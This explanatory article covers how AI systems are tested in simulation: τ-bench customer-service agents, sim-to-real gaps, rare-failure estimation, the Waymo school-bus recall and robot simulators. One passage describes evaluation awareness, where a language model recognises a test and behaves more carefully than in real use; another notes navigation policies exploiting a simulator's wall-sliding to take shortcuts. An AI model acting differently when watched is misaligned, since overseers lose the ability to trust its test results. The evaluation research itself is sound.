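# Testing the robustness of AI systems in simulated environments, and sharing those tests

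## What a simulated test is and what it can show

A simulated environment is an artificial physical, digital or social setting that responds to the actions of the AI system placed in it. Developers observe a system there to estimate how it will perform in real use. They test self-driving software on virtual streets, robots in replica kitchens and warehouses, and software agents on mock copies of office programs. A shop can have a language model talk to simulated customers before letting it answer real ones.

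Developers have good reasons to test AI systems in simulation. Real trials take time and money. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people converse with a customer-service agent for *Lost in Simulation*, they expected each participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. A language model playing the customer can hold many such conversations at once, unattended. Developers can also restart a simulated run from exactly the same state, alter one thing and see what changes. A simulated crash hurts nobody, which matters a great deal for self-driving cars, whose safety would take an impractical number of miles to establish on public roads.

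### One test from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used set of tests for customer-service agents, set in an online shop or at an airline. In one shop task, an invented customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle priced at 54.04 and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she cannot do both.

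The scenario is the specific test situation, made up of the starting state, the events and the task. Here the starting state is a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A written instruction, which the agent never sees, supplies the rest. In it, Mei will take whichever option saves her more, wants to hear both amounts, and is in debt, sad and "very brief".

The simulator, which produces the environment's responses, has two parts in this test. One is ordinary program code, which manages the database and answers a given request from the agent the same way every time. The other is a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer, Mei. It reads the instruction and the conversation so far, then writes Mei's next message, and its wording varies from run to run.

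The system under test is the agent, a second language model with a policy document and fifteen software tools, seven of which can change the database. The agent has to draw out the request, find the order, notice the restriction, calculate the two savings, report them and book the return.

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program marks the run as a pass or fail. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues concede that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for good service. For example, an agent would still pass if it broke the shop's policy by booking the return before Mei confirmed it.

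Part of the test happens outside the software, when someone at the shop reads what share of the 115 retail tasks the agent passed and infers how it will treat real customers. Most of the difficulty with simulated testing is in making that inference.

Repeating the scenario adds some information about robustness, which is how well a system keeps its performance and safe behaviour when conditions vary, including under attack. (NIST, the US standards institute, adopts a similar definition from an international technical specification, though one that speaks only of performance.) If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, Yao and colleagues estimate the chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed as

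$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and average this over the tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model when they wrote, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of eight successes out of eight was only about 25%. Had every task carried the same 61% chance, eight in a row would have happened about 2% of the time, so the failures must have clustered on particular tasks. This is still a narrow slice of robustness. Only the wording of the conversation varied, and nobody was trying to cheat the shop.

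### Simulators and other test settings

*τ-bench* is a benchmark with a simulator inside it. People often use these words, and several neighbouring ones, as if they were interchangeable. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, separate them by what each one holds fixed and what evidence it yields:

- A simulator is a synthetic or emulated environment in which a system can act and see the results of its actions.
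- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed protocol and scoring rule, which allows comparison between systems.
- A digital twin is a virtual representation of a particular physical asset, such as a production line, with data flowing between the two.
- A cyber range is a sealed-off computing environment where people practise or study attack and defence.
- A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement under which an authority supervises a limited trial of a product, and it need not involve any simulation.

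The last of these causes the most trouble in practice. A company that has been through a regulatory sandbox can document that a regulator supervised its trial, but Singh and colleagues warn against treating that record as technical proof of safety.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers relied on simulators long before language models existed, and they divide the question of whether to trust one into three parts. The US Department of Defense gives the official American definitions in Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024). Verification determines whether the simulator accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

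Hall and Turner, who advise US Navy programmes on these procedures, put the definitions in plain terms in *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (2025). Verification checks whether you built the simulator right. In the shop, it would catch a bug that credited Mei's refund to the wrong card. Validation checks whether you built the right simulator, which here would mean comparing the simulated Mei with real customers. Accreditation is the decision to accept the simulator, made by the person who will rely on it. In the shop, a manager would decide to let the test determine whether the agent goes live. Accreditation ends in a yes or a no, but Hall and Turner insist that verification and validation add to confidence by degrees, so a simulator is never simply validated or not.

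Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, states that a model is valid only for a stated purpose. If users want a model to answer several questions, they have to establish its validity for each one, and it may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. They should also set the acceptable margin of error before they start building the model or very soon after. A model is invalid if its accuracy is poor under any set of conditions within its intended domain, and good accuracy under many sets of conditions does not guarantee good accuracy under the others. Sargent adds that each further gain in confidence costs more than the one before and is worth less to the user, so in practice people stop well short of certainty.

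This means the same test can be good for one of the shop's decisions and bad for another. Suppose the simulated customers are too easy, so every agent scores ten points too high. A manager could still use the scores to pick the better of two agents, but would badly underestimate how many customers will leave without a solution.

Fidelity also depends on purpose. It is how closely a simulator reproduces the features of reality that matter for the claim being tested, so more detail does not always increase it. In *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Sargent (2015) advises developers to build the simplest model that meets the purpose, because each increase in accuracy usually requires more data, programming and checking. Singh and colleagues point out that realistic images do not imply realistic contact between objects, so a photorealistic kitchen may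 be useless for testing a robot's grip. Hall and Turner give the example of a trainer for missile operators, in which the missile's simulated range matters much more than the look of the control room. If the simulated missile flies too far, operators will learn to fire at targets beyond its real reach, and if it falls short, they will learn to let reachable targets go.

The validity of a whole test is broader than the validity of its simulator. A test is valid for a specific conclusion about the deployed system if its result supports that conclusion. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) borrows three terms from the theory of psychological testing. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, content validity if it covers all of what it claims to measure, and criterion validity if its scores correlate with some outside result, such as performance after release.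 The refund test could have a flawless simulator and still lack construct validity as a measure of good service, because it checks only the database and a few figures in the agent's messages.

### The quantity sought and four sources of error

A little notation shows where a simulated result can part from the real one. Let $D(s)$ be the frequency of situation $s$ in real use; together these frequencies make up the deployment distribution. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that the system succeeds in situation $s$ in reality. The quantity sought is the average real performance,

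$$P_{\text{real}}=\sum_s D(s)\,p(s).$$

The test has its own mix of scenarios, with frequencies $Q(s)$, and its own pass rate in each, $\hat p(s)$. It yields

$$P_{\text{sim}}=\sum_s Q(s)\,\hat p(s).$$

Apart from the chance variation that comes with a limited number of runs, the two differ by

$$P_{\text{sim}}-P_{\text{real}}=\sum_s\big[Q(s)-D(s)\big]\,p(s)\;+\;\sum_s Q(s)\,\big[\hat p(s)-p(s)\big].$$

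The first sum is the error from wrong scenarios. The second is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's results in simulation and its results in the corresponding real situations. That gap can come from wrong responses by the simulator, wrong verdicts, or a system that behaves differently because it is in a test.

Unrepresentative scenarios can greatly distort a test's result, even with a perfect simulator. If nine in ten real requests are simple, and an agent resolves 95% of the simple ones and 40% of the hard ones, its real success rate is 89.5%. A test with equal numbers of simple and hard requests would report 67.5%. *τ-bench* has a subtler bias because it rewrote each instruction until only one final database state could be correct. This makes scoring easy but leaves out customers who have not made up their minds.

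The clearest measurement of wrong responses from a simulation comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The study replaced the simulated customers in *τ-bench* with 451 people and kept the agent, the 165 tasks and the scoring rule the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, depending on which model played them. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. These models tended to hand over all the information at the start and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes. The 63.6% only approximates the success rate with real customers, because the participants were paid to play a role and had no money of their own at stake.

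The program's verdicts were wrong in both directions in the same experiment. Of the conversations it failed, participants judged 70.6% to be successes, and of those it passed, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. Participants' opinions are an imperfect standard too, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids. Other wrong verdicts can be found without human judges. Caban cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline tasks. When the right course is to refuse a request, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so checking only the database cannot distinguish inaction from a proper refusal.

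The remaining source of error, a newer one, comes from evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The queues, factories and fire departments in Sargent's examples cannot notice that they are being simulated, but a language model reads the test's contents, and an oddly tidy database or an implausibly patient customer may reveal the test. A model that took more care under test than at work would score too high even if the scenarios, responses and verdicts were all faultless. Using people as the customers, as Zhou and colleagues did, does not remove this error, because the shop was still a mock one.

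A simulation can overestimate an agent's success on some tasks and underestimate it on others, and these errors can cancel out in the average. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 of the shop tasks so that the agent's simulated success rates rose in equal steps from 0 to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points less. But it succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation. The average absolute difference across difficulty levels was 15.1 points. Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five simulated runs per task give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the agent failed a task all five times partly through bad luck, it will tend to do better on later attempts, whether with simulated users or people.

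Caban instead treats the errors as losses that multiply. If a test loses 30% of its valid signal through its tasks, 20% through its simulator and 25% through its scoring, then $0.7\times0.8\times0.75$, or 42%, remains. Caban offers this as a heuristic bound, not a theorem, and the formula has no term for a system that behaves differently under test. Unlike the difference between two averages, it does reflect that a simulator may be right on average and still be a poor guide to any particular kind of customer.

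Singh and colleagues therefore want each result reported with the conditions of the test. For the refund agent, the claim would be that it passed a given share of runs, with a given uncertainty, when tested with this simulated customer, on these tasks and under this scoring rule. Such a claim can support a decision to deploy the agent but cannot prove that the decision is right. How much support is enough depends on the harm a false clearance would do, meaning a pass in simulation followed by a failure in the matching real situation. Hall and Turner ask for a great deal of evidence if somebody might die because the simulator was wrong, and accept much less if the mistake would soon correct itself.

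## How test scenarios are chosen and rare failures estimated

A company that wants to test how its driverless car responds to stopped school buses has to choose which scenarios to run. The bus may be on the near or far side of the road, in rain or low sun, with a child halfway across or nobody in sight. Ten such features with five possible values each already make almost ten million scenarios. The company can't run them all, and the ones it chooses determine how far the test's mix of scenarios $Q(s)$ departs from their real frequencies $D(s)$.

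### Where scenarios come from

Recorded events are the natural place to start. A developer can rebuild scenarios from driving logs and crash reports, sample real conversations for a chatbot, or draw on databases that several companies share. Recordings are especially useful because they show how often situations occur. If a fleet's logs contain four stopped school buses per 10,000 miles, the tester has an estimate of $D(s)$ for that situation. But logs lack events that have not happened yet. They also show how people reacted to the driver or system in control at the time, and a bus driver who waved a hesitant car past might react differently to a bolder one.

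Experts can add hazards that nobody has recorded. For example, a tool called PerturbationDrive lists 33 ways of distorting a car's camera image, each at five strengths. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) reports that the most damaging distortions cut a driving system's success rate by 54% in one simulator and by 76% in another. The list doesn't include how often a real camera would produce such images.

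Lists also tend to treat hazards one at a time. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, must report safety defects to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. It disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A car could pass separate tests on construction zones and freeway hazards and still fail when it met the two together. Two months earlier, Waymo had disclosed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Flooding is an obvious hazard to list, but a test run only on slow streets would have missed this fault.

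Developers turn a list of scenarios into thousands of tests by varying the details at random. For a scenario with a stopped bus, a program might draw a speed, a distance and a light level for each run. This covers ordinary variation with little effort, but every run still involves the kind of stopped bus that the scenario describes. If the program draws each detail separately, it also ignores the connections between them, so a school bus is as likely to appear at midnight as at eight in the morning. The program will seldom produce the few combinations that cause trouble.

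Search programs look for those combinations deliberately. They score each run by how close the system came to failing, then alter and recombine the worst runs to make the next batch. Foresee, one of the 2026 tools that Stocco describes, takes a drive without any failure, picks out the moments that nearly went wrong and varies only those. Stocco and his co-workers built STELLAR to apply the same approach to language assistants, such as the one in a car's navigation system. It represents each request as a set of numbers for features such as its content, its politeness and the share of missing words. A language model turns the numbers into a sentence, and later requests build on the ones that the assistant handled badly. In an evaluation with more than 200,000 tests, STELLAR exposed up to 4.3 times as many failures as existing methods.

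A search finds only the kinds of failure its score rewards. If the score measures the distance to the nearest object, the search will never lead to a car that breaks the law at a safe distance from everyone. It will also turn up crashes caused by errors in the simulated physics, because they score as well as realistic ones. Stocco's group therefore runs each scenario in two simulators and favours scenarios that fail in both. By the group's measure, 99% of the failures it found this way were valid, compared with 62% and 46% when it used each simulator alone. Agreement between two simulators is still weaker evidence than a test on a real road, because both simulators may have the same error.

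Language and video models can generate situations that no template contains. A language model can turn a paragraph of traffic law into fifty scripted scenes, and a video model can generate what a car's cameras would record in each. The models tend to produce situations that were common in their training data, and a video may look realistic but break the laws of physics. Nobody knows how often a generated scene would occur per mile of real driving.

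### Why real testing alone is too slow

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

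A customer-service agent that handles 300 refunds without a mistake may therefore still fail one customer in a hundred.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the think tank RAND. The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often than that, a fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because the count has to reach nearly 100 deaths before chance variation shrinks that much.

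Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo's cars had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace, 275 million miles take a little over two and a half years. But this calculation assumes that the driving software stays the same, and it changes every few weeks or months. A release that is in use for seven weeks covers about 14 million miles. Even with no deaths, that record would only rule out rates above roughly 21 deaths per 100 million miles, some twenty times the human rate. Miles driven under earlier releases are still evidence, but only to the extent that the new release behaves like the old ones, which is part of what the company needs to find out.

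### Importance sampling

A simulator that reproduced situations as often as they occur on the road would need as much driving as a road test to measure rare failures, though it could complete that driving faster. If the failure rate is $\mu$ per run, then $N$ plain runs estimate it with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{\mu N}$. For a failure rate of one in a million, an error of 10% takes 100 million runs, nearly all of which pass without incident and so add very little information.

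Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws scenarios from an altered distribution $Q$ and gives each failure a weight, which is the scenario's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{D(s_i)}{Q(s_i)}\,F_i .$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as $Q$ gives a nonzero probability to every real scenario in which the system can fail.

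Suppose that 10% of the altered runs fail and that each failure has a weight of 0.00001. The estimated failure rate is then $0.1\times0.00001$, or one in a million. Because every failure has the same weight, only the fraction of runs that fail varies by chance, and the relative error after $N$ runs is $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1N)}$. This error falls to 10% after 900 altered runs, whereas reaching the same precision with unaltered runs would take about 100 million.

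The estimate depends on $D(s)$, which the tester has to get from another source. If the dangerous situations are really ten times as frequent as the tester assumed, each weight should have been 0.0001, and the true failure rate is one in 100,000. The tester would still get an estimate of one in a million with an error of 10%, because that error covers only chance variation. A million more runs would reduce the chance variation, but the estimate would still be ten times too low.

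A badly chosen $Q$ can do as much damage, and the tester may not notice. Suppose the example includes another kind of failure that also happens once in a million real runs, but that the altered test draws only once in 100,000. The 900 runs have less than a 1% chance of including it, so the tester will almost always report half the true failure rate. If it does turn up, its weight of 0.1 raises the estimate to more than a hundred times its usual value. A few very large weights in the results are therefore a warning that the test samples some kind of failure too rarely.

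O'Kelly, Sinha, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a complete driving system, including its image recognition, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They trained models of the surrounding drivers on recordings of real highway traffic to capture how often each behaviour normally occurs. Their program then ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous, shifted the other drivers' behaviour towards those and repeated, keeping track of the weights. This needed 2 to 20 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

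Failure rates are harder to estimate for long drives, because a drive consists of many small events whose weights multiply. If the altered simulator doubles the chance of twenty events in a row, the run has a weight of about one in a million, and a handful of untypical runs can dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, addressed this by altering as few events as possible. Their simulated traffic drives normally until a critical moment, when a neural network determines whether another car does something hostile. They trained that network only on the critical moments and discarded the long uneventful stretches. They then tested a real car on a highway track and an urban track, feeding simulated traffic into its software. They reported a gain of between 1,000 and 100,000 times. The two papers'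 figures can't be used to rank their methods, because the gain depends heavily on how rare the failure is and on what the method is compared with.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) used importance sampling to estimate how often small language models produce a particular rare output. This gave better estimates than plain sampling or extrapolating from the model's internal activity. However, they could write down the exact distribution of their inputs, which nobody can do for the questions that people will ask a chatbot. To reduce simulation time, Stocco's group trains a program to predict when a crude, fast simulator will agree with a detailed, slow one, so that the slow one has to run only in doubtful cases.

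### Why a search does not give a failure rate

If a search program finds 500 failures in 1,000 runs, that rate is almost no guide to how often the system will fail in use. The program chose those runs because earlier ones had gone badly, so a longer search would have found more failures. The 500 may also be small variations on one event that happens once a century. Without the probability of drawing each scenario, the tester cannot calculate the weights needed to recover the real frequencies. STELLAR's 4.3-fold advantage likewise measures how well it searches, not how reliable the assistant under test is.

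Adaptive stress testing partly accounts for how likely failures are. Lee, Kochenderfer, Mengshoel and colleagues (2015) developed it in *Adaptive stress testing of airborne collision avoidance systems* to test a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. A learning program controls the chance events in the simulation, such as how the pilots respond. It is rewarded for causing a near collision and penalised for each unlikely event it uses, so it searches for the most probable way to fail. This leaves engineers with fewer implausible accidents to review. But the method gives the likelihood of only one path to failure, under the assumed model of chance events. The failure rate adds up all the paths, so a system with one fairly likely way to fail may be safer than one with ten thousand unlikely ways.

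Searching is still a good first step towards estimating a failure rate. Once testers have found the dangerous regions, they can build a $Q$ that samples them heavily and start again with known probabilities. If the aim is to repair the system before release, they may not need a rate at all, since one realistic failure is reason enough to look for its cause.

### School buses and the Waymo recall

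In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because the cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long had a feature that moves the car when it is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or a school bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

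The release went into broad use in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations but no collisions. It installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

None of this establishes whether simulation had missed the fault. Waymo wrote that the fix went out after "successful validation", but did not describe in the recall report what it had tested before the August release. A week before the recall, NHTSA had asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to the behaviour, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Simulation could have missed the fault for several reasons. Waymo may have had no scenario in which a car waits a long time for a bus, its simulated buses may not have moved in ways that triggered the new predictions, or its tests may have recorded a pass as soon as the car stopped.

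Rarity seems a poor explanation for why testing didn't prevent Waymo's robotaxis from illegally passing school buses. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Waymo put its school-bus encounters nationwide at "thousands" a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that means 3,000, Austin's cases alone come to one in every 2,000 encounters nationwide, though this rate is rough because the two figures date from different months. At that rate, 6,000 realistic simulated encounters would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Since 6,000 is a tiny number by the standards of simulated driving, the number of scenarios probably mattered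 less than whether they were realistic and whether the test would have recognised a failure.

Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour trial with two cars. Hafezizadeh, the district official who arranged the trial, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). Such a trial could offer little reassurance, because it took place in a car park and was too short to rule out rare failures. Even if each car had met a bus every two minutes and never made a mistake, by the $3/n$ rule the 240 encounters would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.25%, which is 25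 times the rough rate in Austin.

At least one later case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A simulation of the driving software alone could not have produced this failure, because the car relied on a person's answer. The scenario would also have needed a remote assistant who sometimes gives the wrong answer.

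In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and noted that most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA's count does not show that the cars got worse, because nearly a year had passed since the fix, whereas the faulty release had been in broad use for about two months. A count of failures, like the results of a search, means little without the number of chances to fail. In its letter of December 2025, NHTSA had also asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus.

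## Simulated physical worlds for vehicles and robots

A scenario determines only how a simulated run begins. When a car turns its wheels or a robot closes its gripper, the simulator has to calculate what happens and return the next sensor readings. The system acts on those readings, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. A small early error in the simulation can therefore make the rest of the run differ from what would have happened in reality.

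Developers build simulators for physical systems from hand-made models, from recordings of real scenes, or from neural networks that predict video.

### Physics engines with rendered images

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIMPLER, a set of tests for robot arms. The tests run in a physics engine, a program that calculates how objects move and collide. In one task, an arm has to pick up an empty Coke can. The tests evaluate the robot's policy, the trained program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

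The developers supply the arm's shape and joints, a 3D model of each object with a mass and a friction value, and the positions of the camera and lights. A graphics program draws the view from the robot's camera. The policy takes that image and chooses a small movement of the gripper, which a controller converts into target angles for the joints. The engine then advances the simulation in tiny time steps, calculating the forces in the joints and wherever two surfaces touch. For one of SIMPLER's two robots, the policy acts three times a second and the engine takes 501 steps a second, so 167 steps pass before the policy receives the next image.

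Contact is a common source of error. A real grip depends on how fingertips bend and slip, which the engine reduces to rigid shapes and a few friction values. Li and colleagues found that objects sank into each other during a grasp under one method of calculating contact forces, so they switched to another. When they copied the real controller's settings into the simulator, the simulated arm strayed from the real arm's path and missed the can. They fixed this by replaying recorded movements and adjusting the joints' stiffness and damping until the two paths matched.

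The simulator's masses and friction were typical values for each material, obtained partly by asking GPT-4. Varying the can's mass, the fingers' friction and the drawers' stiffness within plausible limits changed success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. This result covers mostly rigid objects, so it is weak evidence about tasks such as folding laundry or pouring water.

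Rendered images also cause problems because they lack the noise, blur and reflections of real camera images. SIMPLER pastes simulated objects onto a photograph of the real background and copies the real objects' colours onto them. This works only for a fixed camera, and it doesn't reproduce shadows accurately.

### Reconstructions of real scenes

Modelling every object by hand limits how many scenes a test can include. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this work. It starts with one frame of a video of a real robot and the recorded angles of the robot's joints. It finds the camera's position by drawing the robot from different viewpoints until the drawing matches the video. Google's Gemini model then identifies the objects, another model turns each one into a 3D shape, and a depth estimate gives its size and position. Gemini also estimates what the objects are made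 of and how they will behave physically. An image editor fills in the background behind the robot and the objects, and the finished scene is loaded into an ordinary physics engine.

Any part of a reconstructed scene that the camera did not record is a guess. The shape model infers the far side of a mug from its training data, and a bottle's weight is uncertain because a full bottle may look exactly like an empty one. The reconstruction is also subject to every error in the physics engine that runs it.

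Developers of self-driving cars reconstruct stretches of road from camera and laser recordings. These simulations are most reliable while the simulated car follows the path of the car that made the recording. If it leaves that path, the simulator has to show the street from places where no camera has been. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, the simulator has to model how the driver behind would respond, because the recording contains only that driver's reaction to the original car. Replaying the recording unchanged may produce a rear-end crash that a real driver would have avoided, while making every simulated driver attentive and polite may hide a crash that would really happen.

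### World models

A world model is a neural network trained to predict what follows an action, usually as video. It takes the most recent frames and the system's next action and generates the frames that follow, which become part of its input for the next prediction. Nobody has to specify the weight of a can, because the network has learned from its training videos how cans tend to move.

But the network may keep no explicit record of where the can is, so an object may change shape, vanish behind the arm or appear from nowhere. If most of the training videos show successful grasps, the network may show the gripper lifting the can even when it closed on nothing. These errors tend to grow over a long run, because each prediction builds on earlier ones.

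Google DeepMind has evaluated robot policies inside a video model, and Waymo has built a world model for driving. Paired trials in the model and the real world are needed to establish that either one predicts success rates correctly, because realistic video doesn't prove it.

Stocco and his co-workers give the neural network a smaller role. A conventional simulator still calculates the car's motion, while an image-editing model edits the camera's view to show snow, fog or dusk. A program then checks whether the edited images are still valid. This exposed failures in conditions that had seemed free of errors in the plain simulator. Some of these failures may still be caused by flaws in the edited images rather than by the conditions they show.

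### Measuring agreement with reality

The usual way to check a simulator is to run several policies both in reality and in simulation. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated one. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2\,\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}} .$$

Pearson's correlation between simulated and real success rates is 1 when all the points lie on a rising line and near 0 when the rates have no linear relationship. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that it becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Spearman's correlation compares only the two rankings, so it treats swapping two nearly equal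 policies like swapping a good one and a bad one.

Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\,V_{ij},$$

where $V_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, this finds the ranking mistake with the largest gap in real performance, then averages those gaps. Zero is a perfect score.

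Suppose a company has three robot policies, A, B and C, and three simulators to choose from:

| | Reality | Simulator X | Simulator Y | Simulator Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Policy B | 60% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Policy C | 50% | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.067 | 0.133 |

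Simulator Y swaps policies B and C, which differ by 10 points in the real world. It ranks policy A correctly relative to both, so its MMRV is $(0+0.10+0.10)/3$, or 0.067. Simulator Z swaps A and B, which differ by 20 points, so its MMRV is twice as high, although its Spearman correlation is the same.

Simulator X has perfect scores on all three measures, yet all its success rates are 40 points too low. Like the shop test with customers who were too easy, it can be used to pick the best policy but not to tell whether that policy is good enough. Because the error is the same for every policy, a few real trials would be enough to correct it. Methods such as SureSim make this kind of correction by combining simulated and real trials.

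Small samples make all these measures less reliable. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026), which tests how well robots learn from human demonstrations, has only four methods per task, so it calculates its correlations over 16 pairs of method and task. But if one task is harder than another in both simulation and reality, these pooled correlations may be high even when the simulator ranks the methods badly within each task. The benchmark also reports MMRV separately for each task, which avoids this problem.

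### Results from robots

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot. They set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three arrangements, scanned each in 3D and loaded the scans into a simulator called Habitat. Each policy drove five routes per arrangement, three times each, in both the laboratory and the simulator, for 810 runs in total. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

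Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. The correlation was 0.60 on a score that also rewards short routes, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real one stopped. Some policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts.

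Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting raised the correlation for success to 0.84 and for the route score to 0.88. One policy with a real route score of 0.44 had scored 0.69 in the original simulator and 0.42 in the adjusted one. They chose the setting because it suited these nine policies in this room, so 0.84 measures how well the simulator fits known results rather than how well it would predict the results of a new policy. The best setting also had no movement error, though real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspected that their model of the error was wrong.

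SIMPLER applied the same approach to robot arms in about 1,500 trials. Across six policies and three kinds of task on one robot, the correlation averaged 0.92 and the MMRV 0.056. Li and colleagues also tried averaging over scenes with varied lighting, backgrounds and textures, an idea borrowed from domain randomisation, which trains robots on such variations. This gave a weaker correlation of 0.78 and an MMRV of 0.143.

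Simulated success rates were sometimes far from the real ones even when the two were highly correlated. On the Coke-can task with varied scenes, the correlation was 0.96, but the policy Octo-Base picked up the real can in 29% of trials and the simulated can in under 1%. RT-1-X succeeded in 76% of real trials and 49% of simulated ones. In a test of three policies on drawers, matching the images to reality halved the average gap between real and simulated success, from 27 points to 14. But matching only part of the image could make the results worse. With a real background and a realistic drawer but the wrong colours on the arm, the MMRV rose from 0.087 to 0.142.

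Li and colleagues later checked a prediction from SIMPLER. In simulation, Octo-Base succeeded in 0% of trials with the arm's original colours and 29% with one of the adjusted versions, while RT-1-X was much less sensitive to colour. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies. This is better evidence than a correlation over tests that had guided the simulator's design, but it covers only two policies and one kind of change.

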